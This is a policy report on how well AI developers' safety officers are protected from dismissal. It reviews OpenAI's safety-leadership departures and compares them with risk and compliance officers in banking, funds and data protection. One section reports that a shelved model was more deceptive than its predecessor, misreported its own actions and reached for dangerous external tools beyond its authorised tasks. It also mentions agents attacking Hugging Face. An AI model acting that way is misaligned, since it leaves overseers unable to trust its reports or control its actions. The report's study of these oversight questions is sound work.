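The directors had the formal power to remove the chief executive but could not make the removal last. They had also given the staff very little information to judge it by. Their public statement did not describe a single incident, so employees could not check the accusation when deciding whether to side with a leader they knew.

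A month later, OpenAI gave its directors a written right to reverse management's release decisions, KION reported in *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. By then, three of the four directors who had acted against Altman had left, and their successors had recently seen what could happen to directors who opposed him.

### Two heads of one team leave in the same week

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Leike and Sutskever led the team until May 2024, when both resigned and OpenAI disbanded it.

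Leike publicly explained his resignation, complaining that OpenAI had put product launches ahead of its safety culture, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* also quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

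Altman replied that he was sad to see Leike go and that OpenAI had more work to do. He and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman then defended the company's record in a joint statement and credited OpenAI with raising awareness of the risks.

Sutskever gave no such reasons for leaving. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI under Altman, whom he had voted to dismiss six months earlier. He may have changed his mind or preferred to leave without a quarrel. If Leike had been equally polite, outsiders would have learned only that both men had left on friendly terms and that their team had closed.

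Management had no need to remove Leike, because he had no right to approve or block a model, and the operating procedures in OpenAI's 2023 framework gave his team no duties. According to the newsletter Obsolete, *Fortune* reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. The promise covered four years, so a shortfall in the first year was not necessarily a breach. A rule against dismissal would not have helped Leike, but a guaranteed budget might have.

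Leike's resignation may still have influenced OpenAI. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff who object loudly, and sometimes quit in public, have a remarkable record of changing companies' behaviour, partly because companies fear losing people they need. OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee later in May 2024, and Leike's criticism may have hastened that, although OpenAI didn't say so. But Leike could put this pressure on OpenAI from within only once. He soon joined Anthropic, and someone else had to argue for computing power inside OpenAI.

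### The heads of preparedness

Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023. He was an ally of Altman's who resigned in protest when the board dismissed Altman, then returned with him. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to a research job on AI reasoning.

OpenAI presented this as a promotion of sorts. Altman wrote that Madry was working on a "very important research project", and a spokesperson told Reuters (2024) that Madry would have a bigger role in the research organisation. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still work on core AI safety. But a person who saw the internal announcement told The Information that the new job did not look nearly as prominent as the old one (*OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*).

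Neither Madry nor OpenAI has described a disagreement. A group of senators wrote to Altman about safety less than a week after Madry was reassigned. The timing made the move look worse, but the letter almost certainly did not cause it. The effect on OpenAI's safety staff is a stronger reason for concern. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Madry was the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If that is right, management could considerably reduce safety staff's influence by reassigning one person, whatever its motive.

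His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025. OpenAI did not announce the change, and Candela disclosed it on LinkedIn about three weeks later, writing that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team. He said he chose the move after years away from hands-on work, and there is no particular reason to doubt him.

OpenAI then told Obsolete that it had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), with Sandhini Agarwal as chair, and had divided preparedness work among several teams. This moved influence from a team head with no fixed term to the chair of a group whose members serve one year at a time. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). It is unclear whether she was still chair or why she left.

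OpenAI seems to have had no head of preparedness for most of a year until February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Altman, the chief executive, announced the appointment himself and called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate". This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Altman helped choose him. About five months later, Scandinaro moved to a research job during the disputed reorganisation of his team.

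None of the three heads stayed in the post for a full year. Each move has an innocent explanation, and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that nobody appears to have lost a job in the latest one. TNW also gives the best argument for spreading the work across teams: a central risk team's warnings can end up filed and forgotten, while specialists working alongside engineers may be able to fix a problem.

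Even so, a safety head only a few months into the job is poorly placed to resist a release. They may not know what their predecessor warned about or what management promised in reply. They have also had little time to win the trust of the directors, who would have to back them against the chief executive. A guaranteed term of two or three years would have prevented an unwanted transfer, but it would not have kept Candela in the role if he wanted to return to writing code.

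### Safety under a research executive

OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), relaying *Wired*, gives the same account of the new reporting line.

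Heidecke and Scandinaro are the clearest examples of people leaving posts named in a frontier safety policy, in their case OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but neither man is known to have opposed a release.

According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chen argued that the change would give safety staff an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside a research division has less independence and less power to delay a product. Safety staff may catch more problems early, when they are easier to fix, but still find it harder to insist on a delay at the end, because their manager is also responsible for the research they want to delay.

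TNW lists an earlier change that at first looked like a transfer. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist. He had left the company by August. He may have found a better job, but it is also easier for a company to lose an executive who has no team.

### Dismissals with two explanations

Gebru, Mitchell and Beiermeister are relevant because each had opposed management on a matter within her expertise, and in each case the company attributed her departure to something other than the disagreement. Their cases concern research ethics and product rules more than catastrophic risk, and none of the three held a post set out in a frontier safety policy. Google had no such policy when Gebru and Mitchell left, and OpenAI's policy gives no role to a vice president for product policy, the job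 Beiermeister held.

Gebru and Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020, Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had reviewed the paper, set conditions for staying, and said she would agree a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and cited an email to colleagues in which she had criticised the company. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google dismissed her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper had arrived too late for proper review and ignored relevant work.

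Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Press reports said she had been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal.

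More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter about Gebru, and Google later changed how it handles the departure of senior staff, but it did not rehire her. OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated in four days. The main difference was bargaining power. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave at once, and Microsoft was ready to hire them, while Gebru's supporters were a small fraction of a company with over 100,000 employees. A safety officer who loses a post will probably be in Gebru's position more often than Altman's.

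According to press reports in February 2026, OpenAI had dismissed Beiermeister the month before over an allegation of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, partly because she doubted that OpenAI could keep it away from minors. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders have no good way to choose between the two accounts without the findings of OpenAI's investigation.

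### Three researchers and an outside reviewer

The most recent dismissals relate more closely to frontier safety policies. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in autumn 2026. None of them is known to have sat on the SAG.

The three worried about new model designs that would reason without writing down their intermediate steps. Those written steps let people check what a model is doing, and OpenAI had used them to work out how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, after OpenAI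 authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak's second disagreement with the company was about how much access to give METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI let investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, and he said internally that METR might not get enough access. Glaese, the vice president responsible for both research and safety, wanted to be sure that outsiders could not see OpenAI's intellectual property.

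In September a news site published details of how OpenAI's latest model worked, and the company opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages between some of them and Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three. The company says they violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking anything. The researchers also say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled.

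Wang's account differs from the other two. She says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI's side deserves to be taken seriously. A company can forbid unapproved messaging apps, and details of OpenAI's designs did reach the press. Its research leaders also say they agree with the three about keeping models' reasoning visible, which makes it less likely that the company dismissed them simply for that opinion. But the three had argued for more outside scrutiny, and OpenAI dismissed them over contact with an outsider. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. Even a justified dismissal could have that effect if the staff never see the evidence.

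A rule allowing dismissal only for good cause would probably not have kept any of these people in their jobs, because their employers gave reasons that would count as good cause if true. OpenAI's own security team investigated the three researchers, and management acted on the result. The three wrote to OpenAI's board in October, after they had lost their jobs. A useful protection for a safety officer would therefore have to let someone outside management decide whether the stated reason was true before the dismissal took effect.

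### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not met the company's standards in internal tests. The decision matched the judgement of Jain, whom the press by then described as head of safety systems rather than interim head. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain's explanation that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what it had done.

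GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its own actions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it tried to use external tools even where this could be dangerous. It also gave up less often on hard tasks, an improvement customers would notice. The day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

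This is evidence that OpenAI's management does not always put a launch first. It also shows that a safety leader can criticise an OpenAI model by name in the press with the company's approval. Jain, who had taken over only two months earlier and reported to a research executive, had no special protection.

OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is much weaker evidence that a safety officer can prevail over management, because the two sides may not have disagreed. OpenAI has not explained who made the decision, what its Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether anyone in management wanted to release the model. Altman had publicly supported a slower pace of development earlier that month, and OpenAI had just halted some training after its agents misbehaved again. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been a commercial risk as well as a safety risk, and OpenAI could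 keep selling the previous model. A better test would be a case in which the chief executive badly wanted to release a model whose dangers customers would not notice.

### Why so few disputes become visible

Nearly all of these cases come from OpenAI, perhaps partly because journalists follow it closely. Other developers have had public departures too. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers resigned from both OpenAI and Anthropic within a single week in February. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity. But no account has emerged of a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, or of one involving Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk. There may have been no such disputes, or the people involved may have settled them in private.

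OpenAI also has high turnover among executives outside safety. Its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy all left within about a month in summer 2026. One unnamed source told Axios that the company was removing underperforming leaders, and Brockman presented the changes as a shift in corporate focus. Nobody has published the comparisons needed to show that OpenAI removes safety leaders for dissenting, which are whether they lose their posts more often than other executives and whether the critics among them go first.

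Resignations can conceal pressure, since management never has to remove someone who gives up and leaves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI remained by that August. He thought that people were "individually giving up" and did not describe a purge or a coordinated protest.

Some of those who left OpenAI also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024 the company asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and they risked losing their vested shares if they refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press exposed it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. Friendly farewells before then are therefore weak evidence that the people leaving were content.

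Disputes that safety staff win are probably the hardest to find. If a safety leader persuades a chief executive to run two more weeks of tests, the model comes out a little later and neither has a reason to mention it. Even colleagues may not hear of it. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that staff could not tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its word. Press coverage is therefore skewed towards disputes that ended badly, and it can't show how often safety officers disagreed with management and kept their posts.

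## Does protection against dismissal help risk officers in other industries?

Protection against dismissal probably makes it easier for risk officers to keep objecting, but there is little direct evidence that it makes their companies safer. The main studies of bank risk officers measure the officers' rank, pay or reporting line, or whether the post exists, but not who can dismiss them. Several inquiries examined the dismissal of a risk officer at the British bank HBOS. The case suggests that requiring a board's consent to a dismissal protects an officer only if the directors are willing to hear the officer's objections.

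### Compliance chiefs at investment funds

US investment funds have one of the strictest rules on dismissing a compliance officer. A fund usually has no staff of its own. An outside company, called the adviser, manages its money and often employs the chief compliance officer, who checks that the fund follows the law and its own policies. Without a special rule, the adviser would choose the person who checks its work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addressed this conflict of interest in 2003 with rule 38a-1.

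Under the rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the fund's board, including a majority of its independent directors (broadly, those without ties to the adviser), must approve the officer's appointment and pay. Removal requires the same approval. The version on FindLaw allows it "only with the approval of" the board, so the adviser can't remove the officer alone.

Suppose a fund has seven directors, five of them independent, and the adviser wants to replace a compliance chief who keeps finding violations. The two directors from the adviser and two independent directors vote for removal. That is a majority of the board, but removal also requires a majority of the independent directors, so the officer stays. For firms that deal in security-based swaps, a type of derivative, the Code of Federal Regulations requires only a majority of the board, so the same four votes would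 remove the officer.

The fund's officer must also meet separately with the independent directors at least once a year, and the adviser's staff may not put undue pressure on the officer (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The yearly meeting is a modest requirement, but a similar one would give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) a routine way to reach the directors without seeming disloyal.

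The officer still depends on the adviser in other ways. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *The Board/CCO Relationship* says that the rule lets directors hire and fire the officer and stop the adviser from doing so, but that an effective officer also needs a strong relationship with the adviser's staff. Those staff hold the records the officer has to check. An officer who works for the adviser may also hope for a promotion there, which the directors can't guarantee.

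The rule is weaker for unit investment trusts, a type of fund that has no board. The fund's main distributor or sponsor approves the officer's removal, and both have a commercial interest in the fund. An AI developer without a board, which xAI may be, would also struggle to find someone independent to approve the officer's removal.

### Chief risk officers at banks

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets international standards, recommends a similar rule for banks. Its current guidance is *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). According to a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer and "other changes" to the position (BIS's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*).

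The words "other changes" would arguably also cover a loss of duties or a new reporting line, which a narrow rule on dismissal misses.

Under the principles, a bank that removes its chief risk officer should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The discussion is probably more valuable than the disclosure, because the supervisor can ask what the officer had been warning about and check the answer against the bank's records. In a public notice, the bank can simply say that the officer has left to pursue other opportunities.

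The Basel Committee's principles bind banks only where national authorities adopt them. The European Union made part of them binding in a 2013 directive, under which a bank cannot remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the directors who supervise management.

The US Federal Reserve relies more on the reporting line. A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company to report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive, and requires the officer's pay to be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. The current Code of Federal Regulations also requires the risk committee to receive the officer's reports at least every quarter. These provisions do not require the directors' consent to dismiss the officer.

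A bank has good reason to have its risk officer report to the directors and to require their consent before anyone can remove the officer. Reporting to the directors lets the officer warn them about a risk, but the chief executive may still dismiss the officer afterwards without asking them. A consent rule protects the officer until the directors vote, but directors who have never heard from the officer will know the dispute mainly from the chief executive's account. Those who have received the officer's reports every quarter are harder to mislead about a dismissal.

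### Heads of internal audit

Internal auditors check a company's controls from the inside, and their profession has its own written rules. Standard 7.1 of the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which covers the independence of the head of internal audit, calls on the board to authorise that person's appointment and removal and to allow meetings without senior management present.

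An earlier draft, from 2023, went further and made the board responsible for appointing the head of internal audit, according to BDO's *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024*. A board that only authorises an appointment can let management choose the candidate, as long as the directors agree.

The head of internal audit must also confirm at least once a year that the audit function is independent, according to Wolters Kluwer's (2024) guide to the standards. This gives the auditor a routine occasion to report interference. But an auditor who fears dismissal may not report the threat to a board that may side with management, so the confirmation is less reliable when the auditor's independence is under threat.

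The institute can set conditions for auditors, but it has no authority over the boards that employ them. If a board lets the chief executive dismiss an auditor without board approval, the institute can't fine the directors or order them to take the auditor back. The auditor can only point out that the company no longer meets the profession's standards. The audit standards are like promises in a frontier safety policy, which mostly rely on the company wanting to be seen keeping them.

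### Data protection officers

Data protection officers check how an organisation handles personal data. Article 38(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids their employer to dismiss or penalise them for performing their tasks. It also bars the employer from telling them how to do those tasks and requires them to report directly to the highest level of management.

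The ban on penalties is broader than a rule on removal alone because it can also cover a lost promotion or a pay cut. However, the employer may give another reason for the penalty. A chief executive tired of an officer's objections can say that the company is reorganising, and the officer must then argue that the objections were the real cause.

German law closes much of this gap by generally allowing an employer to end a data protection officer's employment only for just cause, even when the reason is unrelated to data protection. Leistritz, a German company, challenged that rule after it dismissed its officer with ordinary notice while it was outsourcing its legal and data protection work. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz* explains that German law required Leistritz to have such an officer, although the GDPR did not.

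The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the stricter German protection in *Leistritz* (2022). But according to the law firm Wiggin, the court also said that national law may not keep officers in the job if they lack the necessary qualifications or fail to perform their tasks. Keeping such officers would undermine the rule's purpose, which is to protect people's data.

Under a later EU ruling, a data protection officer may not also decide why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer would then be "marking their own homework", in the words of a commentary on JD Supra. A similar rule for AI developers would probably prevent the executive in charge of model research from also serving as safety officer, as Jared Kaplan did at Anthropic.

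### Paul Moore's dismissal from HBOS

HBOS, the bank formed by the 2001 merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, dismissed its head of group regulatory risk, Paul Moore, in late 2004. The bank collapsed four years later, and Moore became a well-known example of a risk officer who lost his job after giving warnings. The record supports some of his criticisms of the bank, but the reason for his dismissal is disputed.

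The most detailed official account is the FCA and PRA's *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015). The two regulators replaced the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised HBOS at the time. They date Moore's tenure to the calendar year 2004, but Moore gave the dates as 2002 to 2005 in a memorandum reproduced in Kamakura's *A case study in risk management failure*. He wrote that he reported to the finance chief, Mike Ellis, and oversaw executives' compliance with FSA rules.

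Moore says he warned the bank that it was "going too fast". He believed its aggressive sales and lending endangered customers and financial stability, according to *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower*. City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports that he also described a culture that was threatening to people whose job was to check on others.

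In autumn 2004 HBOS was reorganising its risk function under a new, more senior group risk director. On 25 October Ellis told the FSA in confidence that the bank planned to appoint Jo Dawson to the post and that Moore would report to her. By Moore's account, he learned on 8 November that he was redundant. Two days later the chief executive, James Crosby, told the FSA that Moore would leave by agreement.

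Moore and his solicitor took his case to the FSA on 20 December. He alleged that HBOS had dismissed him for doing his job well, that Crosby had broken the bank's personnel policies, and that Dawson was not fit for her new post. The FSA postponed the approval Dawson needed to take the job, and HBOS commissioned an outside inquiry.

#### The KPMG inquiry

HBOS chose the accounting firm KPMG, which was its external auditor. Moore had been a KPMG partner. The FSA saw a possible conflict of interest and wanted Moore's formal consent to the choice, but it did not press HBOS to get it. KPMG used investigators from outside its audit team, although one of the two partners involved had worked in the same team as Moore. Moore later said he had not objected to KPMG or to the individual partners at the outset.

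The investigators interviewed 28 people over about 80 hours and reported in April 2005. They saw no evidence that HBOS had made Moore redundant for doing his job too well. They concluded that a key factor was the quality of his relationships with important colleagues, including Dawson. They also found that the bank had no defined process for making someone as senior as Moore redundant.

The finding about relationships is hard to interpret. An officer who challenges a sales division will often get on badly with the people who run it, so poor relationships can result from doing the job well. They can also be a sign of poor work, and KPMG thought Moore could have done more to clear up confusion about what his team was supposed to do.

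The bank's non-executive directors, who were not part of its management, also criticised Moore. KPMG told the FSA that their outspoken criticism made the case against him "largely incontestable". The FSA accepted the report and closed the matter in May 2005.

The FCA and PRA concluded ten years later that appointing KPMG had been inappropriate even by the standards of the time. But they thought the inquiry appeared comprehensive and the FSA could reasonably rely on it. They also noted that Crosby had complained in writing to KPMG that its investigators interviewed "far too many people for far too long", which doesn't suggest a whitewash.

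#### What happened to the risk function afterwards

Dawson took over as group risk director without technical expertise in risk. HBOS used the post to prepare executives for bigger jobs, and one manager told the FSA that she could use it as a launch pad. KPMG had found her fit for the role provided that specialists supported her. Angela Smith, one of the most important of those specialists, left in mid-2005.

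Before leaving, Smith told the FSA that senior management placed little weight on improving risk management in the business divisions. The FSA noted that she had been a candidate for Dawson's job, which might explain her negative tone. It continued to question the risk function but did not carry out a significant investigation. The FCA and PRA later thought that her concerns and the FSA's own should have made the FSA question how far it could rely on the bank's controls.

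HBOS had three group risk directors between January 2005 and 1 October 2008, when it needed emergency support from the Bank of England. After Moore published his account in February 2009, Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the FSA. The FSA still rejected the allegation that Crosby had dismissed Moore for doing his job, according to The Independent's *FSA was concerned about HBOS for years*. Crosby told a parliamentary commission that the bank had in no way removed Moore for being a source of challenge, The Herald reported.

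#### What Parliament found

In its April 2013 report on HBOS, the commission called the risk function "a cardinal area of weakness" and its problems "a matter of design, not accident". It held Crosby responsible for that design, his successor Andy Hornby for failing to correct it, and particularly Lord Stevenson, who was chairman throughout (UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013)).

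According to Bright Law's *Case study*, the commission thought the risk directors were weak because they lacked experience in risk, had lower status than the operating divisions, and knew that their best career prospects lay elsewhere in the bank. An officer who hopes to work for a division later has a reason not to antagonise it, even if nobody threatens to dismiss them.

These conclusions support Moore's general criticism of how HBOS treated risk, but they do not settle why Crosby dismissed him. Keeping Moore also probably would not have saved the bank. The commission attributed the losses that would have made HBOS insolvent to three divisions: about £25 billion in corporate lending, £14.5 billion in Australia and Ireland, and £7.2 billion in the treasury division, which managed the bank's funding and investments. Moore's complaint to the FSA was about the retail division. He said his relations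 with all the others were good and constructive, and his job was to oversee compliance with rules, not the quality of corporate loans.

### Would any of these rules have kept Moore in his job?

The table applies each kind of protection to Moore's case, assuming that it covered his post.

| Protection | Probable effect at HBOS in 2004 |
|---|---|
| The board and most independent directors must consent, as at US funds | The directors would have voted first, but non-executives who thought so little of Moore would probably have approved his removal |
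| The board must consent, and the bank must disclose the removal and explain it to the supervisor, as in the Basel principles | The same vote, followed by a public notice and a discussion with the FSA |
| The officer reports to both a board committee and the chief executive, as at large US banks | No obstacle to dismissal, but Moore would have had his own channel to the directors |
| The employer may not dismiss the officer for performing the role, as under the GDPR | Moore would have had to link his dismissal to his warnings, and KPMG found no such link |
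| The employer needs just cause, as under German data protection law | HBOS would probably have needed a stronger reason than a reorganisation |

Only the German rule would have had a good chance of keeping Moore in his job. Fraser, a journalist, reported Moore's related argument that HBOS could not make a post redundant if the regulator required the bank to have it. Under a just-cause rule, HBOS could still have tried to prove that Moore performed badly, but it would have had to produce evidence.

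It is generous to assume that the protection covered Moore's post. The Basel principles protect the chief risk officer, but Moore was to report to the new group risk director, so a rule limited to the top post would not have helped him. AI developers would also have to choose whether to protect staff below the top post. If a company protects only its most senior safety officer, management can still replace the people who produce the evidence that officer relies on.

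Moore wanted risk officers to report to non-executive directors, because executives responsible for growth have a conflict of interest when they hear a warning. But he admitted that HBOS's non-executives were not always qualified for this. The FCA and PRA also found that the board lacked experience and knowledge of banking. Directors without that knowledge find it hard to tell whether an officer's warnings are correct, so they may judge him by how well he gets on with his colleagues, which they can observe. Anthropic's outside directors could face the same difficulty.

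Timing also worked against Moore, who left his post at the end of December 2004, before KPMG began its interviews. Even if KPMG had supported him, HBOS would have had to take him back when the arrangements for replacing him were already in place. He would have had a better chance if the inquiry had finished before his dismissal took effect, although the bank would then have had to work for some months with a risk officer it wanted to remove.

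### What studies of bank risk officers measure

HBOS is one bank, so statistical studies of many banks should in principle give better evidence. Three prominent studies reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different things.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared the share returns and return on equity of US banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Most of the usual governance measures, such as more independent directors, did not have the same benefit.

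Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) measured the risk function's strength more broadly in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They built an index for more than 70 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. Its components included whether the chief risk officer was one of the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks with a higher score one year had lower tail risk the next, meaning their shares lost less on their worst trading days.

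Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) reported a less encouraging result in *The Hazards of Expert Control*. They studied 157 large US banks over the same period and found that banks with a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that later proved dangerous. They suggest this happened because many risk officers believed that derivatives, properly managed, could increase shareholder value, and because trading desk managers took less care to police themselves once their bank had a risk officer.

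These findings can be reconciled because Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had a risk officer at all, while the other two studies looked at the officer's standing or access to the board. A bank can create the post without giving the officer much influence, and its traders may then feel reassured by a safeguard that does little. HBOS had a group risk director while it built up many of its worst loans. Engineers at an AI developer could likewise test a model less carefully because they expect the safety officer to catch any problem.

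None of the studies measures who could dismiss the risk officer. Boards that hear directly from an officer may also tend to control the officer's removal, but the two don't always go together, as the Federal Reserve's rule shows. Ellul and Yerramilli use pay, which is an even less direct measure of dismissal protection. High pay probably signals that an officer has influence, but it also gives the officer more to lose in a dispute.

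#### Cautious banks may choose stronger officers

It is also uncertain whether a direct reporting line causes banks to do better in a crisis. A cautious board may give its risk officer a direct reporting line and also avoid reckless lending. The bank would then do well because of the board's caution, not the reporting line. The study by Aebi and colleagues is particularly open to this objection because it covers a single crisis.

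Ellul and Yerramilli deal with part of the problem by using each bank's score from the year before and comparing banks with themselves over time, so a bank's long-standing caution can't explain the result. But a board might become more cautious after a bad year, promote its risk officer and cut back its lending. The officer could then appear to have caused a change that the directors had already decided on.

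The same objection applies to the study by Pernell and colleagues, with the opposite effect. A bank that planned to trade more complex derivatives had good reason to hire a risk officer first. Its derivatives trading would then grow after the appointment without the officer causing the growth.

A better test of dismissal protection would compare banks that a law forced to adopt it with similar banks that the law did not cover, before and after the law took effect. The test would need to measure more than the number of dismissals, which might fall because the rule protected officers or because boards had appointed officers who rarely objected.

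### Which protections AI developers could adopt

An AI developer could adopt much of the fund rule and parts of the Basel principles without a new law or a regulator. Under the fund rule, its board could require the consent of most independent directors to appoint, pay or remove the safety officer, and require the officer to meet those directors alone at least once a year. Following the Basel principles, the board could also require their consent for any major change in the officer's duties and promise to announce a removal.

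A self-imposed rule is easier to undo than the SEC's. A fund's directors can't exempt their fund from rule 38a-1, but an AI developer's board could repeal its own resolution just before a disputed dismissal. The company could make repeal harder by putting the rule in its charter, which normally can't be changed without the stockholders' approval. It could also put the rule in its published safety policy, so that a breach might expose the company to California's fines.

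The developer could also promise in its safety officer's employment contract to dismiss them only for just cause. A court would then decide whether the company had kept the promise. But US courts rarely order an employer to take someone back under such a contract, so the officer might win compensation and still lose the post. A company that urgently wants to release a model might be willing to pay that compensation.

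Just cause may also be harder to define for an AI safety officer than for a fund's compliance chief. A compliance chief mostly compares the fund's conduct with written rules, so others can check whether a reported violation was real. A safety officer may have to judge whether a model's good test results can be trusted. If the officer delays three models that would have caused no harm, management and the officer can disagree about whether the delays showed poor judgement or reasonable caution. An outside reviewer would need access to the models and the test results to decide who was right.

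Other protections depend on a supervisor with legal powers. Under the Basel principles, a bank's supervisor hears the reasons for a removal and can usually demand the documents behind them. Under the GDPR, authorities can fine a company that breaks the rules on data protection officers up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An AI developer can promise to explain a dismissal to an outsider, but the company controls what the outsider sees unless the outsider can inspect its records.

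A supervisor can also gain influence through the power to approve a successor. At HBOS, the FSA delayed approving Dawson until it had heard KPMG's preliminary findings. A similar power over AI developers would stop a chief executive from quickly installing a successor to approve a disputed model, but the supervisor would have to be willing to refuse. An HBOS official told the FSA that Crosby thought it should not second-guess his choice, and the FSA approved Dawson even though its staff had doubted that she was suitable.

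## What do AI laws and governance proposals require?

None of California's AI safety law, the European Union's code of practice and the White House Accord specifies who must appoint or can remove a developer's safety officer. The EU code comes closest, because it calls for developers to assign responsibility for severe risks to particular levels of the company. A dissenting officer's main legal protection is whistleblower law, which usually applies only if the officer has made a certain kind of report.

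| Law or proposal | Binding? | Safety post or body | Rule on appointing or removing a safety officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | None required; developers describe their own "internal governance practices" | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, though the AI Act duties behind it bind | Responsibilities at five levels, with a chief risk officer as an example | None |
| White House Accord | No | An internal team and an independent board committee | None |
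| Dario Amodei's five principles | Proposal | Outside evaluators who work inside the company | None known |

### How SB 53 could make a company's own rule binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out. An officer, a committee or a set of procedures could meet that requirement.

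SB 53 defines the framework as "technical and organizational protocols", so a developer could include a rule that only the board may remove its safety officer. The law would then require the company to follow that rule. However, California's attorney general enforces this part of the law, so an officer removed in breach of the rule could report the breach but could not sue over it to get the job back.

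The company could still repeal the consent rule first. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it, so a board willing to help the chief executive could drop the rule and let him replace the officer before telling the public.

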